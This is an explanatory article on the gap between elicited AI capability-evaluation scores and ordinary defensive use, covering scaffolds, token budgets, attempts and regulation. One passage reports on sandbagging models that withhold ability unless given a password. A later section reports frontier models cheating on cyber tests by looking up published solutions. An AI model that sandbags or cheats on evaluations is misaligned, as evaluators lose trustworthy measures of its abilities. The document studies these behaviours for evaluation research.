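# How AI cyber and science scores change between tuned evaluations and ordinary defensive use

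## Why capability evaluations use generous conditions

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Governments, AI companies and independent testers run these evaluations before and after a model's release. In cybersecurity and the life sciences, the evaluations mostly test for danger, such as whether the model could help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. People who defend networks or do protective research use the same models. How well the scores measure the benefit to these users depends on the test conditions, because a model's performance on the same tasks changes with the tools, time and number of tries it has.

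Suppose a government evaluator and a hospital security analyst both ask the same model to find a flaw in a piece of server software. The evaluator has spent weeks building a program that gives the model suitable debugging tools, and she runs the test ten times with a limit of thirty million tokens per run. The analyst opens a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex with its default settings, types two sentences and checks the result before her next meeting. If the model finds the flaw in four of the evaluator's ten runs and finds nothing for the analyst, neither of them has made a mistake, because they wanted to know different things.

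### What an agent does in one loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as guidance for outside testers. The guidance defines an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and works out for itself how to accomplish its task. The program that runs the loop is the scaffold, which some writers call a harness.

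In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes a proposed action, such as a command that lists the open ports on a target machine. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer, captures the output, shortens it if it is very long and adds it to the record for the next turn. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or when the scaffold stops it at some limit.

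Scaffolds range from a few hundred lines of code to elaborate systems. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built four for one set of experiments. The simplest gave the model two tools, for running Bash and Python commands. The most complex added web browsing, file editing and vision, and had the model write eight possible actions at every step. A second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, then picked the best one.

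Tokens are the units in which models read and write text, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. They add up faster than a newcomer might expect, because the model reads the whole record again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold trims nothing, then *n* steps take 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in all. Two hundred steps come to about 20 million, although the record itself is only 200,000 tokens long at the end. So a budget in the tens of millions need not mean that the model wrote a library. (It also means that two budgets are comparable only if both testers counted the rereading, as METR did.)

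An attempt is one run at a task from a fresh start, with no memory of earlier runs. Evaluators make several because the results vary. METR (2024) found that success could vary considerably between runs of the same agent with the same instructions. For most results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each model ten times on each task. An agent that succeeds in four of ten attempts has a success rate of 40%, but it gets full credit for the task under pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

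Many cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag tasks, a format from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short string of characters, called the flag, where a contestant can reach it only by exploiting a weakness, such as a badly designed cipher. Producing the flag proves that the contestant broke in, so a computer can grade the task without an expert.

### Why risk tests aim near the ceiling

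A company that justifies releasing a model by saying it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack is making a claim about every way anyone might use it. One capable group with one working method would disprove that claim. Failure with a crude scaffold and a small budget is therefore weak evidence, because someone else may have a better scaffold. The evidence is stronger if the model still fails after skilled people have spent substantial effort and money trying to make it succeed.

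Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance on a task, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, budgets or further training. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) gave three reasons for measuring what a model could do with plausible improvements instead of testing it as it is. First, someone may modify the model, particularly if its developer publishes it or a thief copies it. Second, even if nobody can modify it, many users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting can achieve. Third, a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder.

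Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the developer's own testers as substitutes for the people the developer is worried about. Their results are reassuring only if they are at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as those people would be. This is hard to achieve when the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public and methods keep improving, because no team of testers can stand in for every machine-learning researcher in the world.

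METR's guidance on handling failures shows most clearly how far this reasoning can move a score away from what ordinary use would produce. METR calls some failures "spurious" because they have an easy and general fix, such as when the scaffold accidentally cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. Other failures are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators were to correct every spurious failure in the final test by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the failure at that point and continuing, or simply counting the run as a success. This is sensible in a risk test, since a determined attacker would make the same repairs. But a defender whose agent refuses or gives up halfway has no finished work, however easily an expert could have fixed the problem.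 METR offered these rules as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation under them.

Measuring what defenders gain requires an average over the people who will actually use the model, with the tools and patience they have. The International Network's guidance allows evaluators seeking the upper bound to adjust prompts from run to run to reduce refusals or help the model understand the task, but says those interested in practical usefulness should keep the test as close as practicable to the conditions of use. The choice of statistic also depends on the purpose, with mean accuracy suited to typical performance and worst-case figures to risk assessment. Tests of agents fall outside the formal scope of the guidance, though the Network considers that its practices apply to many of them.

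Generous conditions can still produce misleading scores. If evaluators adjust prompts and scaffolds on the same tasks they later report, they may end up measuring how well the set-up fits those tasks. The resulting score can overstate even what a well-funded attacker would achieve on a new target. The International Network calls this practice one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends using a few tasks for exploration and some 70 to 80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% unseen until the end.

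Attackers and defenders both work under a range of conditions. Many criminals use whatever tools are at hand, while some security companies build scaffolds as good as any evaluator's. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for. A test under modest conditions may therefore be the right risk test for an unskilled attacker.

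### Where the elicitation gap came from

In late 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues quantified the idea that a trained model has more ability than a first test reveals. Their paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted "post-training enhancements" into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). Because a gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with one on a coding test, the team converted every improvement into training compute, the computing power used to create a model. The "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train a model that reaches some score with an enhancement, and *C′* is the compute a model would need to reach the same score without it.

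In one case that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 candidate answers to each mathematical word problem, and a second model selected the most promising. Together they did better than a single model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues drew these figures from other researchers' published results, and were confident in the general picture but not very confident in any single estimate.

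Choosing among 100 answers made each question roughly 200 times as expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues observed that running costs hardly matter to someone who wants to demonstrate once that a capability exists, but matter a great deal to someone who uses the model on a large scale. An attacker with one valuable target is close to the first case, while a hospital that wants to check all its software every week is in the second. Davidson and colleagues were mainly concerned with danger, and they proposed a "safety buffer", under which developers would introduce protective measures before a model reached the level of ability considered hazardous, because cheap enhancements might later raise it to that level.

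In March 2024 METR published its guidelines with an evaluation protocol and a set of experiments. There it used the phrase "elicitation gap" for the difference between the performance an evaluator had measured and the performance that further work on the same model could reach. To judge whether the gap was small enough, METR asked whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's results. The protocol also said that the compute budget for a task should be at least twice what human labour on that task would cost.

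METR made a first estimate of the gap's size by running versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks with 500,000 tokens for each, a budget at which the agents had stopped improving. With the simplest scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version that OpenAI had trained further succeeded on 30%. METR's own tools, prompts and action-picking model raised that to 38%, but this last increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. The result is old, it concerns models far weaker than today's, and only two of the tasks were about cybersecurity. Still, it shows that much of what people call elicitation may already be in the product an ordinary customer buys.

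UK AISI's protocol followed on 16 July 2025, as part of its *Science of Evaluations* series. The institute defined "capability elicitation" as experiments that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training, and said it was worried that weak testing would lead the government to underestimate risk. It cited research estimating that such techniques help as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, close to the range Davidson and colleagues had reported. It also proposed using elicited scores as an inexpensive forecast of future models' abilities, a use the earlier work had barely discussed. If such forecasts are right, untuned agents running later models will achieve part of what tuned agents achieve today, so the defender's shortfall is partly a delay.

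All three works address how much better people might do than a test result shows. For defenders, the gap that matters is the drop in score from generous conditions to ordinary ones.

### What developers and regulators ask testers to match

Companies' own safety frameworks set rather loose requirements for how hard testers should try. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The policy also describes the people who might misuse its models to make biological and chemical weapons. For known types of weapons, these are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new types, they are teams with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. But the chapters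 on risk thresholds and risk reports do not translate those descriptions into a level of elicitation, such as a token budget or a number of attempts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats elicitation as a partly unfinished science, since the company is still investing in elicitation techniques for risks that it studies but does not yet formally track.

The European Union is more explicit. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code to accompany the EU's rules for the most capable models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art, by adapting computing time, scaffolds and tools and by fine-tuning the model. They must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. They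 must also give their evaluation teams enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, which most defenders will never see. The Commission considers at least 20 working days appropriate for this work for most risks and methods.

Practice has moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers against the code. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 records flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 credits the model with a task if any of five attempts succeeds.

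The code also requires signatories to match the model's expected use context, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access", based on the products into which they or others plan to build it. This second duty comes close to the defender's question. A company could meet both duties with two sets of runs, one under an attacker's best conditions and one under a customer's usual ones. The European Commission put both duties in the same appendix on elicitation, where it did not ask for a separate score from each.

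## What the gap is and how to measure it

With a separate score for each set of conditions, anyone could subtract one from the other. The result means something only if the tester has recorded every condition that can change a score. In symbols, a score is

*S*(*m*, *T*, *s*, *b*, *k*, *f*),

the share of the tasks in set *T* that model *m* solves with scaffold *s*, a budget of *b* tokens per attempt, *k* attempts at each task and feedback *f*. Feedback is whatever the agent learns about the correctness of its answers. It ranges from nothing at all to oracle feedback, where the test itself tells the agent whether an answer is right. The gap is the elicited score minus the routine score:

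*G* = *S*(*m*, *T*, *s*₁, *b*₁, *k*₁, *f*₁) − *S*(*m*, *T*, *s*₀, *b*₀, *k*₀, *f*₀).

Subscript 1 marks the generous conditions of a capability evaluation, and subscript 0 marks the ordinary tools and limits of a particular defender. Both terms use the same model and tasks, so *G* measures only the effect of the conditions.

Keeping the model the same takes more than matching its name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve one model with materially different capabilities, for example because they allow different input lengths. The record also has to include the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model writes before it acts. This setting fits best under the budget, since reasoning uses tokens.

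*G* is a net figure, so gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on one model. The best scaffold solved 147 software issues. In total, 184 issues were solved by at least one scaffold, but only 52 were solved by all five. Two scaffolds with equal scores can therefore fail on different tasks, and a defender who switches between them would lose some solutions and gain others.

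### Four units for one difference

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks under generous conditions and 20 under routine ones. (These numbers are invented, as are all those below that have no named source.) The gap is 60 percentage points, or a ratio of four to one. Near the ends of the scale, the two measures can disagree about which gap is larger. A fall from 6% to 1% is only five points but a ratio of six to one, while a fall from 95% to 70% is 25 points but a ratio of only about 1.4. The fall from 95% to 70% also raises the failure rate sixfold, from 5% to 30%, which may be what matters to a defender who has to fix every vulnerability. Ratios are unstable when the routine score rests on one or two successes, and undefined when it is zero.

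A third unit is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that length, and finds the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon on the institute's cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

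The same change in horizon can change a score a lot or a little, depending on how long the tasks are. Let the chance of success on a task of length *t* be 1/(1 + e^(−log₂(*h*/*t*))), where *h* is the 50% horizon, and let the routine conditions cut *h* from 16 hours to 2. Success falls from 99.8% to 95.3% on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and from 82% to 18% on tasks that take 5 hours and 40 minutes. A defender with mostly short tasks would hardly notice the eightfold drop in horizon. At the top end, horizon estimates also depend on a handful of long tasks, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

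A model can score lower under routine conditions than under generous ones and still cost less per success. In a hypothetical example, the generous conditions allow ten $20 attempts at each of 100 tasks. The 1,000 attempts cost $20,000, and 640 of them succeed, at about $31 per success. Together they solve 80 different tasks. Under routine conditions, the model makes one $2 attempt at each task and solves 20, at $10 per success. The routine score is a quarter of the generous one, and each success costs about a third as much. However, many of the 640 successes are repeat solutions to the same tasks. The generous conditions solve 60 more tasks for an extra $19,800, or $330 per additional task, and a defender would have to compare that price with what an unfixed flaw might cost. A higher score does not always cost more. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested 15 combinations of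 model and scaffold on general-assistant tasks, and the most accurate combination at the harder of two levels was also the cheapest.

### Neighbouring gaps

METR's elicitation gap is the best attainable score minus the measured score, while the defender's gap is the measured score minus the routine score. If the best attainable score is 80%, the routine score is 30%, and an evaluator spends another month raising the measured score from 60% to 75%, METR's gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. The defender's gap grows from 30 points to 45, even though defenders are no worse off. A growing defender's gap may therefore only mean that evaluators have become better at elicitation.

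*Frontier Lag* (2026) measures a different gap, between the models that academic papers evaluate and the best models at the time. *G* excludes this gap because it is a difference between models.

A model may also score badly because it is sandbagging, or withholding what it can do. Researchers study this with models they have trained to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one that answers correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly when it does not. A poor scaffold or a short budget does not cause this failure, and writing the first words of the model's answer for it restored part of the missing ability. If a model underperformed only in evaluations, its elicited score would drop and the gap would look too small. This is hard to rule out. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025)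 used ten purpose-built models and one team of detectors, too few to estimate how often detection works, and cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

Safety refusals also need to be counted separately, because a tester may have access that customers lack. For example, AISI ran cyber tests with the developers' filters switched off.

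Finally, both scores come from the same test tasks, so *G* cannot measure how well either score predicts success on a hospital's network. A capture-the-flag task always contains a weakness to find, but a real server may not. The International Network adds that a model may behave differently when its input contains cues that suggest a test, which real work is unlikely to contain.

### How the order of removal changes the shares

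The table uses invented scores to illustrate how much of the gap comes from the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts. The generous conditions are a tuned scaffold, 30 million tokens and ten attempts. The routine conditions are an off-the-shelf agent, 2 million tokens and one attempt. The table covers every combination of these settings, with the same feedback throughout, and the ten-attempt column gives pass@10.

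| Scaffold | Token budget | Ten attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 30 million | 80% | 64% |
| Off-the-shelf | 30 million | 74% | 54% |
| Tuned | 2 million | 62% | 42% |
| Off-the-shelf | 2 million | 44% | 20% |

Removing the tuned scaffold first, then the large budget, then the additional attempts lowers the score from 80% to 74%, 44% and 20%, so the scaffold accounts for 6 points, the budget for 30 and the attempts for 24. Removing them in the reverse order lowers the score from 80% to 64%, 42% and 20%, so the attempts account for 16 points, the budget for 22 and the scaffold for 22. The scaffold's share is nearly four times as large in the second order, although the model, the tasks and the total drop are the same.

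The two figures differ because the resources partly substitute for one another. With 30 million tokens and ten tries, an agent can recover from a clumsy tool. With 2 million tokens and one try, a scaffold that wastes tokens on long printouts ends the run. Both calculations are correct. A well-funded evaluator would lose 6 points by giving up the tuned scaffold, and the ordinary defender would gain 22 points by adopting it.

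A fully crossed design, in which the tester runs every combination, removes the need to choose an order and shows the effect of each change from any starting point. Starting from the routine setup, the tuned scaffold alone adds 22 points, the larger budget alone adds 34 and the additional attempts alone add 24. These gains sum to 80, but a defender who makes all three changes gains only 60, which is the entire gap. Averaging each part's contribution over all six orders, a method that game theorists call the Shapley value, divides the gap into 14 points for the scaffold, 26 for the budget and 20 for the attempts. That division is fair in a defined sense, but for a defender who can make only one improvement, the separate gains are the relevant figures, and the larger budget's is the biggest.

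Crossed designs need fewer runs than they seem to. Ten runs in each of the four rows are enough to fill both columns, because the average over the ten is the single-attempt score. Even so, published studies usually cross only some of the conditions. Starace crossed three scaffolds with five models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) crossed six models, five benchmarks and two kinds of feedback, all with one scaffold.

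Starace's experiment also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The simplest scaffold came with a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the experiment partly compares tools. A software fault also stopped many of Claude Opus 4.7's runs. On the harder tasks, its scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 14 points if the stopped runs count as failures, and by 28 points if they are excluded. The difference for GPT-5.5 was 6 points, so a scaffold effect measured on one model may not apply to another.

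Scaffold and budget are also hard to separate because a scaffold can change how many tokens an agent uses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) discusses this problem for one of its scaffolds, which let the Codex agent stop to report a difficulty and then carry on. In every comparison on two sets of puzzles, the agent used more tokens (weighted by price) with this scaffold than without it. The additional reasoning may have produced the better scores, but an agent that gets further also has more to do, and so uses more tokens. Testers should therefore record how much of its budget each run used, as well as the budget itself.

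### Truncated runs and capped runs

A tester with runs at 30 million tokens can get the score at 2 million by truncating those runs, without rerunning the model. McFadyen and colleagues drew their capability curves this way. If κᵢ is the number of tokens at which run *i* first reached a correct answer, the score at budget *b* is the share of all runs with κᵢ ≤ *b*, so one set of long runs gives the whole curve. AISI's horizons of 2 and 14 hours depend on the same kind of truncation.

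Truncating a long run at 2 million tokens gives the same result, apart from chance, as a fresh run capped at 2 million, provided the agent never learns its budget and the scaffold does nothing different as the limit approaches. The results diverge when the agent can see the cap. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that search agents chose different strategies when they knew how much budget remained, and got better results with fewer resources. Truncation misses this improvement, so it can understate what a defender gets from a small budget.

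An evaluation score can also overstate how well a model would do in ordinary use. On most benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct. They then rescored the runs in which models received no feedback, counting only the first or the last submission, and solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They thought this scoring was arguably closer to real use. On a set of medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

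Rerunning the tasks with the cap in force shows how the agent copes with it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable programs, stopped runs at 5 million tokens and later repeated the stopped ones without that limit. Some agents did much better, but most of the shortfall remained. In 39 of the original 60 runs, the agent had ended the run itself by marking the task complete, sometimes very early, and a larger budget cannot help in those cases. Keeping track of a budget is also a separate skill. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget. A capped run measures strength and budget awareness together, which is right for a routine score because both affect the results a defender gets.

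Capped runs also have drawbacks. Each budget needs a new set of runs, so chance differences between sets affect the result. The form of the cap matters too. Evaluators may limit steps, tokens, time or spending, as AISI notes, and an agent that sees a countdown may act differently from one that is stopped without warning. Neither method reproduces what happens when an analyst reaches her usage limit and resumes the same job the next morning.

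Testers can easily make the mistake of rerunning only the failures, which gives the model a second try as well as a larger budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that two models with 2 million tokens succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, adds that rerunning one model's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Some of that increase may come from the second try. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each task at any budget would go from 50% to 75% if the tester reran only its failures.

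### Cheating and remembered answers

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. Every model AISI checked tried this at least sometimes. An agent with more tokens and attempts has more chances to find a shortcut, which inflates the elicited score and widens the gap. The gap can also narrow if the evaluator seals the test off from the internet but the defender's off-the-shelf agent can search the web and find published solutions.

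*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, is the largest audit of the problem in cyber tests. It tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions: one that didn't mention cheating, one that asked for a legitimate solution, and one that warned that cheating meant automatic failure. This produced 1,518 traces, or complete records of a run. A language model examined every trace, a program searched for patterns the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

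Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, while the average solve rate, which counts only clean passes, was 26.1%. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them cleanly. In nearly all cases of cheating, the models had searched the web for the event or the published solution.

The 26.1% figure may understate the models' real ability, because the clean solve rate was higher with the other instructions, at 36.0% after the request to work legitimately and 34.4% after the warning. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, eight of them clean, to 20 passes, all clean. Subtracting the cheated passes can understate what a model can do, because a model that looks up an answer might have solved the task without it. The audit also flagged any search for a named challenge, even if it turned up nothing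 useful. Each combination had only one run, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for single models.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of Dreadnode's tasks with no instruction and on 8.7% after the warning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the figure on AISI's own cyber tests was 14.1% of runs. Looking up a known fix is good work for a defender, but it does not help with a flaw that nobody has described yet. A fair measurement of the gap applies the same rule to tuned evaluations and ordinary defensive use, preferably by blocking the web in both and checking the transcripts.

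Time horizons are especially sensitive to the rule for scoring cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a 50% horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The choice of rule changed the horizon more than twentyfold, whereas AISI's twentyfold increase in budget changed it about sevenfold.

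Remembered answers are harder to spot, because a model that was trained on the solution doesn't need to search for it. They usually shrink the gap, since recall takes few tokens and works with any scaffold. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 40 of 100 tasks and solves those with either generous or routine resources. Of the 60 new tasks, it solves 36 with generous resources and 12 with routine ones. The overall scores are 76% and 52%, a gap of 24 points, but on the new tasks alone they are 60% and 20%, a gap of 40 points. New or private tasks are the best protection against this.

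### Hard cases for the definition

An off-the-shelf agent with 50 million tokens per attempt combines a defender's scaffold with an evaluator's token budget. In the notation above, it is a mixed condition (*s*₀, *b*₁) and belongs in one of the middle rows of a crossed table. Whether it counts as routine depends on how many tokens the defender normally uses. It may well be routine for a security firm that leaves Codex running overnight before every software release.

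A defender may also have a better scaffold than the evaluator, in which case *G* can be negative. A gap of −10 points is a valid result, but a worrying one for the evaluator, because it shows that the elicited score was at least ten points below what the model could achieve.

The number of attempts depends on the period measured. A hospital that runs the same agent on the same server every Monday makes 52 fresh attempts in a year. Its weekly score is a single-attempt score, while its yearly score is closer to pass@52, provided that the software has not changed and somebody recognises the one good report among the misses. The tester has to choose the period before calling either score routine.

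Some products run several copies of a model on one job and return only the result they rank highest. The user makes one request and gets one answer, so this is best treated as a single attempt with a compute-intensive scaffold, and the tokens of all the copies count towards the budget. If an analyst reads the output halfway through and points the agent to the right file, she has supplied feedback, and a run without her help should be recorded under a different *f*.

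## Tuned scaffolds compared with off-the-shelf agents

The scaffold is the easiest test condition for a defender to copy, because she can change it by installing a different program. How much she gains depends on what the tuned scaffold has that her off-the-shelf agent lacks.

### What a tuned scaffold adds

Specialised tools do work that a model does badly by itself, such as pausing a running program to inspect its memory. A planning step makes the model set out an approach, and sometimes estimate how hard the task is, before it acts. Memory keeps findings outside the conversation, so they aren't lost when the conversation gets too long. Some scaffolds divide the work among several agents with different instructions. Others compare several possible next steps and continue from the best one. A checker tests a claimed result before the scaffold accepts it.

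Security researchers have combined these parts in many ways. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) describes two systems for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. MAPTA has three agents: one coordinates, one does the work in an isolated environment, and one requires proof that each finding is real. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, a difficulty estimate, a tree search over lines of attack, and a memory store.

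A general coding agent has some of what a tuned scaffold provides, even without security features. Dhakal and colleagues point out that much of web testing is ordinary programming, in which the agent writes a script, runs it, reads the response and revises it. The script can repeat steps in a loop and store results in a variable or file. Claude Code can also start subagents and keep a to-do list. However, Codex and its competitors lack a tree search over attacks, a store of security knowledge and an independent checker.

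A tuned scaffold can also turn advice into a fixed rule. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* compared a general Codex-based agent with one built for a particular set of puzzle games. The specialised agent scored higher, even though it had no extra knowledge of the rules. Using a script instead of the model to decide when to restart a game recovered about 34 to 60% of the difference on its own.

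### The large effects of 2024

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, revisited a test on which Meta had found that language models did badly. Meta's prompt showed the model the source code of a small program and required an immediate answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model reason for up to 16 steps and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check of each claimed solution. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another.

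Those top scores also used 20 attempts per task, where Meta's had used one. GPT-4 Turbo's intermediate results separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the extra attempts. On the first group of tasks, a single attempt went from 0.02 with Meta's prompt to 0.71 with Naptime, so most of the gain came from the scaffold. On the second group, a single attempt with Meta's prompt scored 0.16. Building the test programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes memory errors easier to detect, doubled this to 0.32 without an agent. Naptime then raised the single-attempt score only to 0.36, but it raised the 20-attempt score from 0.42 to 0.76. Repeated one-shot guesses soon stopped helping, while each run with tools could pursue a different idea.

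Glazunov and Brand also found that the instructions could matter as much as the tools. Adding one sentence saying that the task required exploiting a vulnerability raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the first group from 0.26 to 0.72. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was too weak to use the tools reliably, gained almost nothing from Naptime on that group.

The second well-known case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school level. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, list the earlier results. GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100 tasks, and Google DeepMind's agent had solved 24 of the 81 it tried. EnIGMA, a scaffold with specially designed interactive tools, had reached 72 of 100. Turtayev and colleagues, at Palisade Research, then solved 81 of 85 without any interactive tools. (They left out 15 tasks that their set-up could not run properly.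 Counting those as failures gives 81%, still above EnIGMA.)

Palisade's agent reasoned before each action, made a plan partway through and had up to 30 turns in each of five attempts. The test's original scaffold allowed ten actions, cut every output to 500 characters and showed the model only its last five steps. With that scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks when given one attempt at each, and 43 when given ten.

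Turtayev and colleagues then changed one feature of their finished agent at a time. When they restored the original way of reading the model's commands, the agent solved eight fewer tasks, the largest drop from any scaffold change. It solved four fewer with ten turns instead of 30, three fewer without the plan, and three fewer without the extra software. A tree search over possible actions, which they tried separately, did no better than the simpler agent. The agent sometimes produced flags that belonged to other tasks, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training, but this would not explain why the same model did so much better with a different scaffold.

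Much of the gain in both cases came from removing handicaps, such as the ban on reasoning and the truncated outputs. Off-the-shelf agents now lack most of these handicaps, so the 2024 figures don't reliably show how much a tuned scaffold adds today.

### Plain coding agents on 104 web tasks

Dhakal and colleagues measured how much a plain coding agent can do without added security features. They used the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each with a hidden flag. They planted a new random flag for every run so that agents could not succeed by recalling a memorised one. Three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, each made two passes through the tasks using GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a cap of $0.75 per task. In later passes, the researchers tested two security prompts and two newer models, with caps of $1.50 and $5 for the newer models.

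| Agent and model | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 65 | $12.00 |
| Codex, GPT-5, detailed security prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Codex, GPT-5, security system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 | $50.49 |
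| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 | $69.53 |

Codex with GPT-5 got the same score in both passes but solved a different set of tasks each time, with 59 tasks solved in both passes and another 22 in only one. Averaged over both passes, Codex solved 67.3% of the tasks, OpenCode 53.4% and Pi 50.0%, so choosing Codex over the other off-the-shelf products raised the score by 14 to 17 points. OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5, which may account for some of that lead.

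A security prompt is the easiest kind of tuning, and probably the first that a defender would try. Neither prompt raised the average score, which fell to 58.7% with one and 61.5% with the other, and each pass cost more. The prompts may not have caused the drop, because scores vary a lot by chance. For example, Pi lost 12 tasks between two passes under identical conditions.

The specialised systems' published scores are higher than those of Codex in a single attempt. MAPTA scored 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 points above Codex with the same model, and PentestGPT V2 scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, a lead of 5.2 points. Dhakal and colleagues took both scores from the systems' own papers without rerunning them, and had to repair about 40 of the test applications for their own runs. MAPTA's lead of ten tasks is also smaller than the difference between Pi's two passes. A benefit of 5 to 10 points is therefore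 plausible but not established.

Newer models made a larger difference. With Codex unchanged, moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 25 points, to 92.3%. The spending cap also rose, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the tasks for no more than $0.75 each. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than PentestGPT V2's best published result, 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. Scores this high leave little room for any scaffold to show a benefit on this test.

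### Claude Code and Codex against an evaluator's scaffolds

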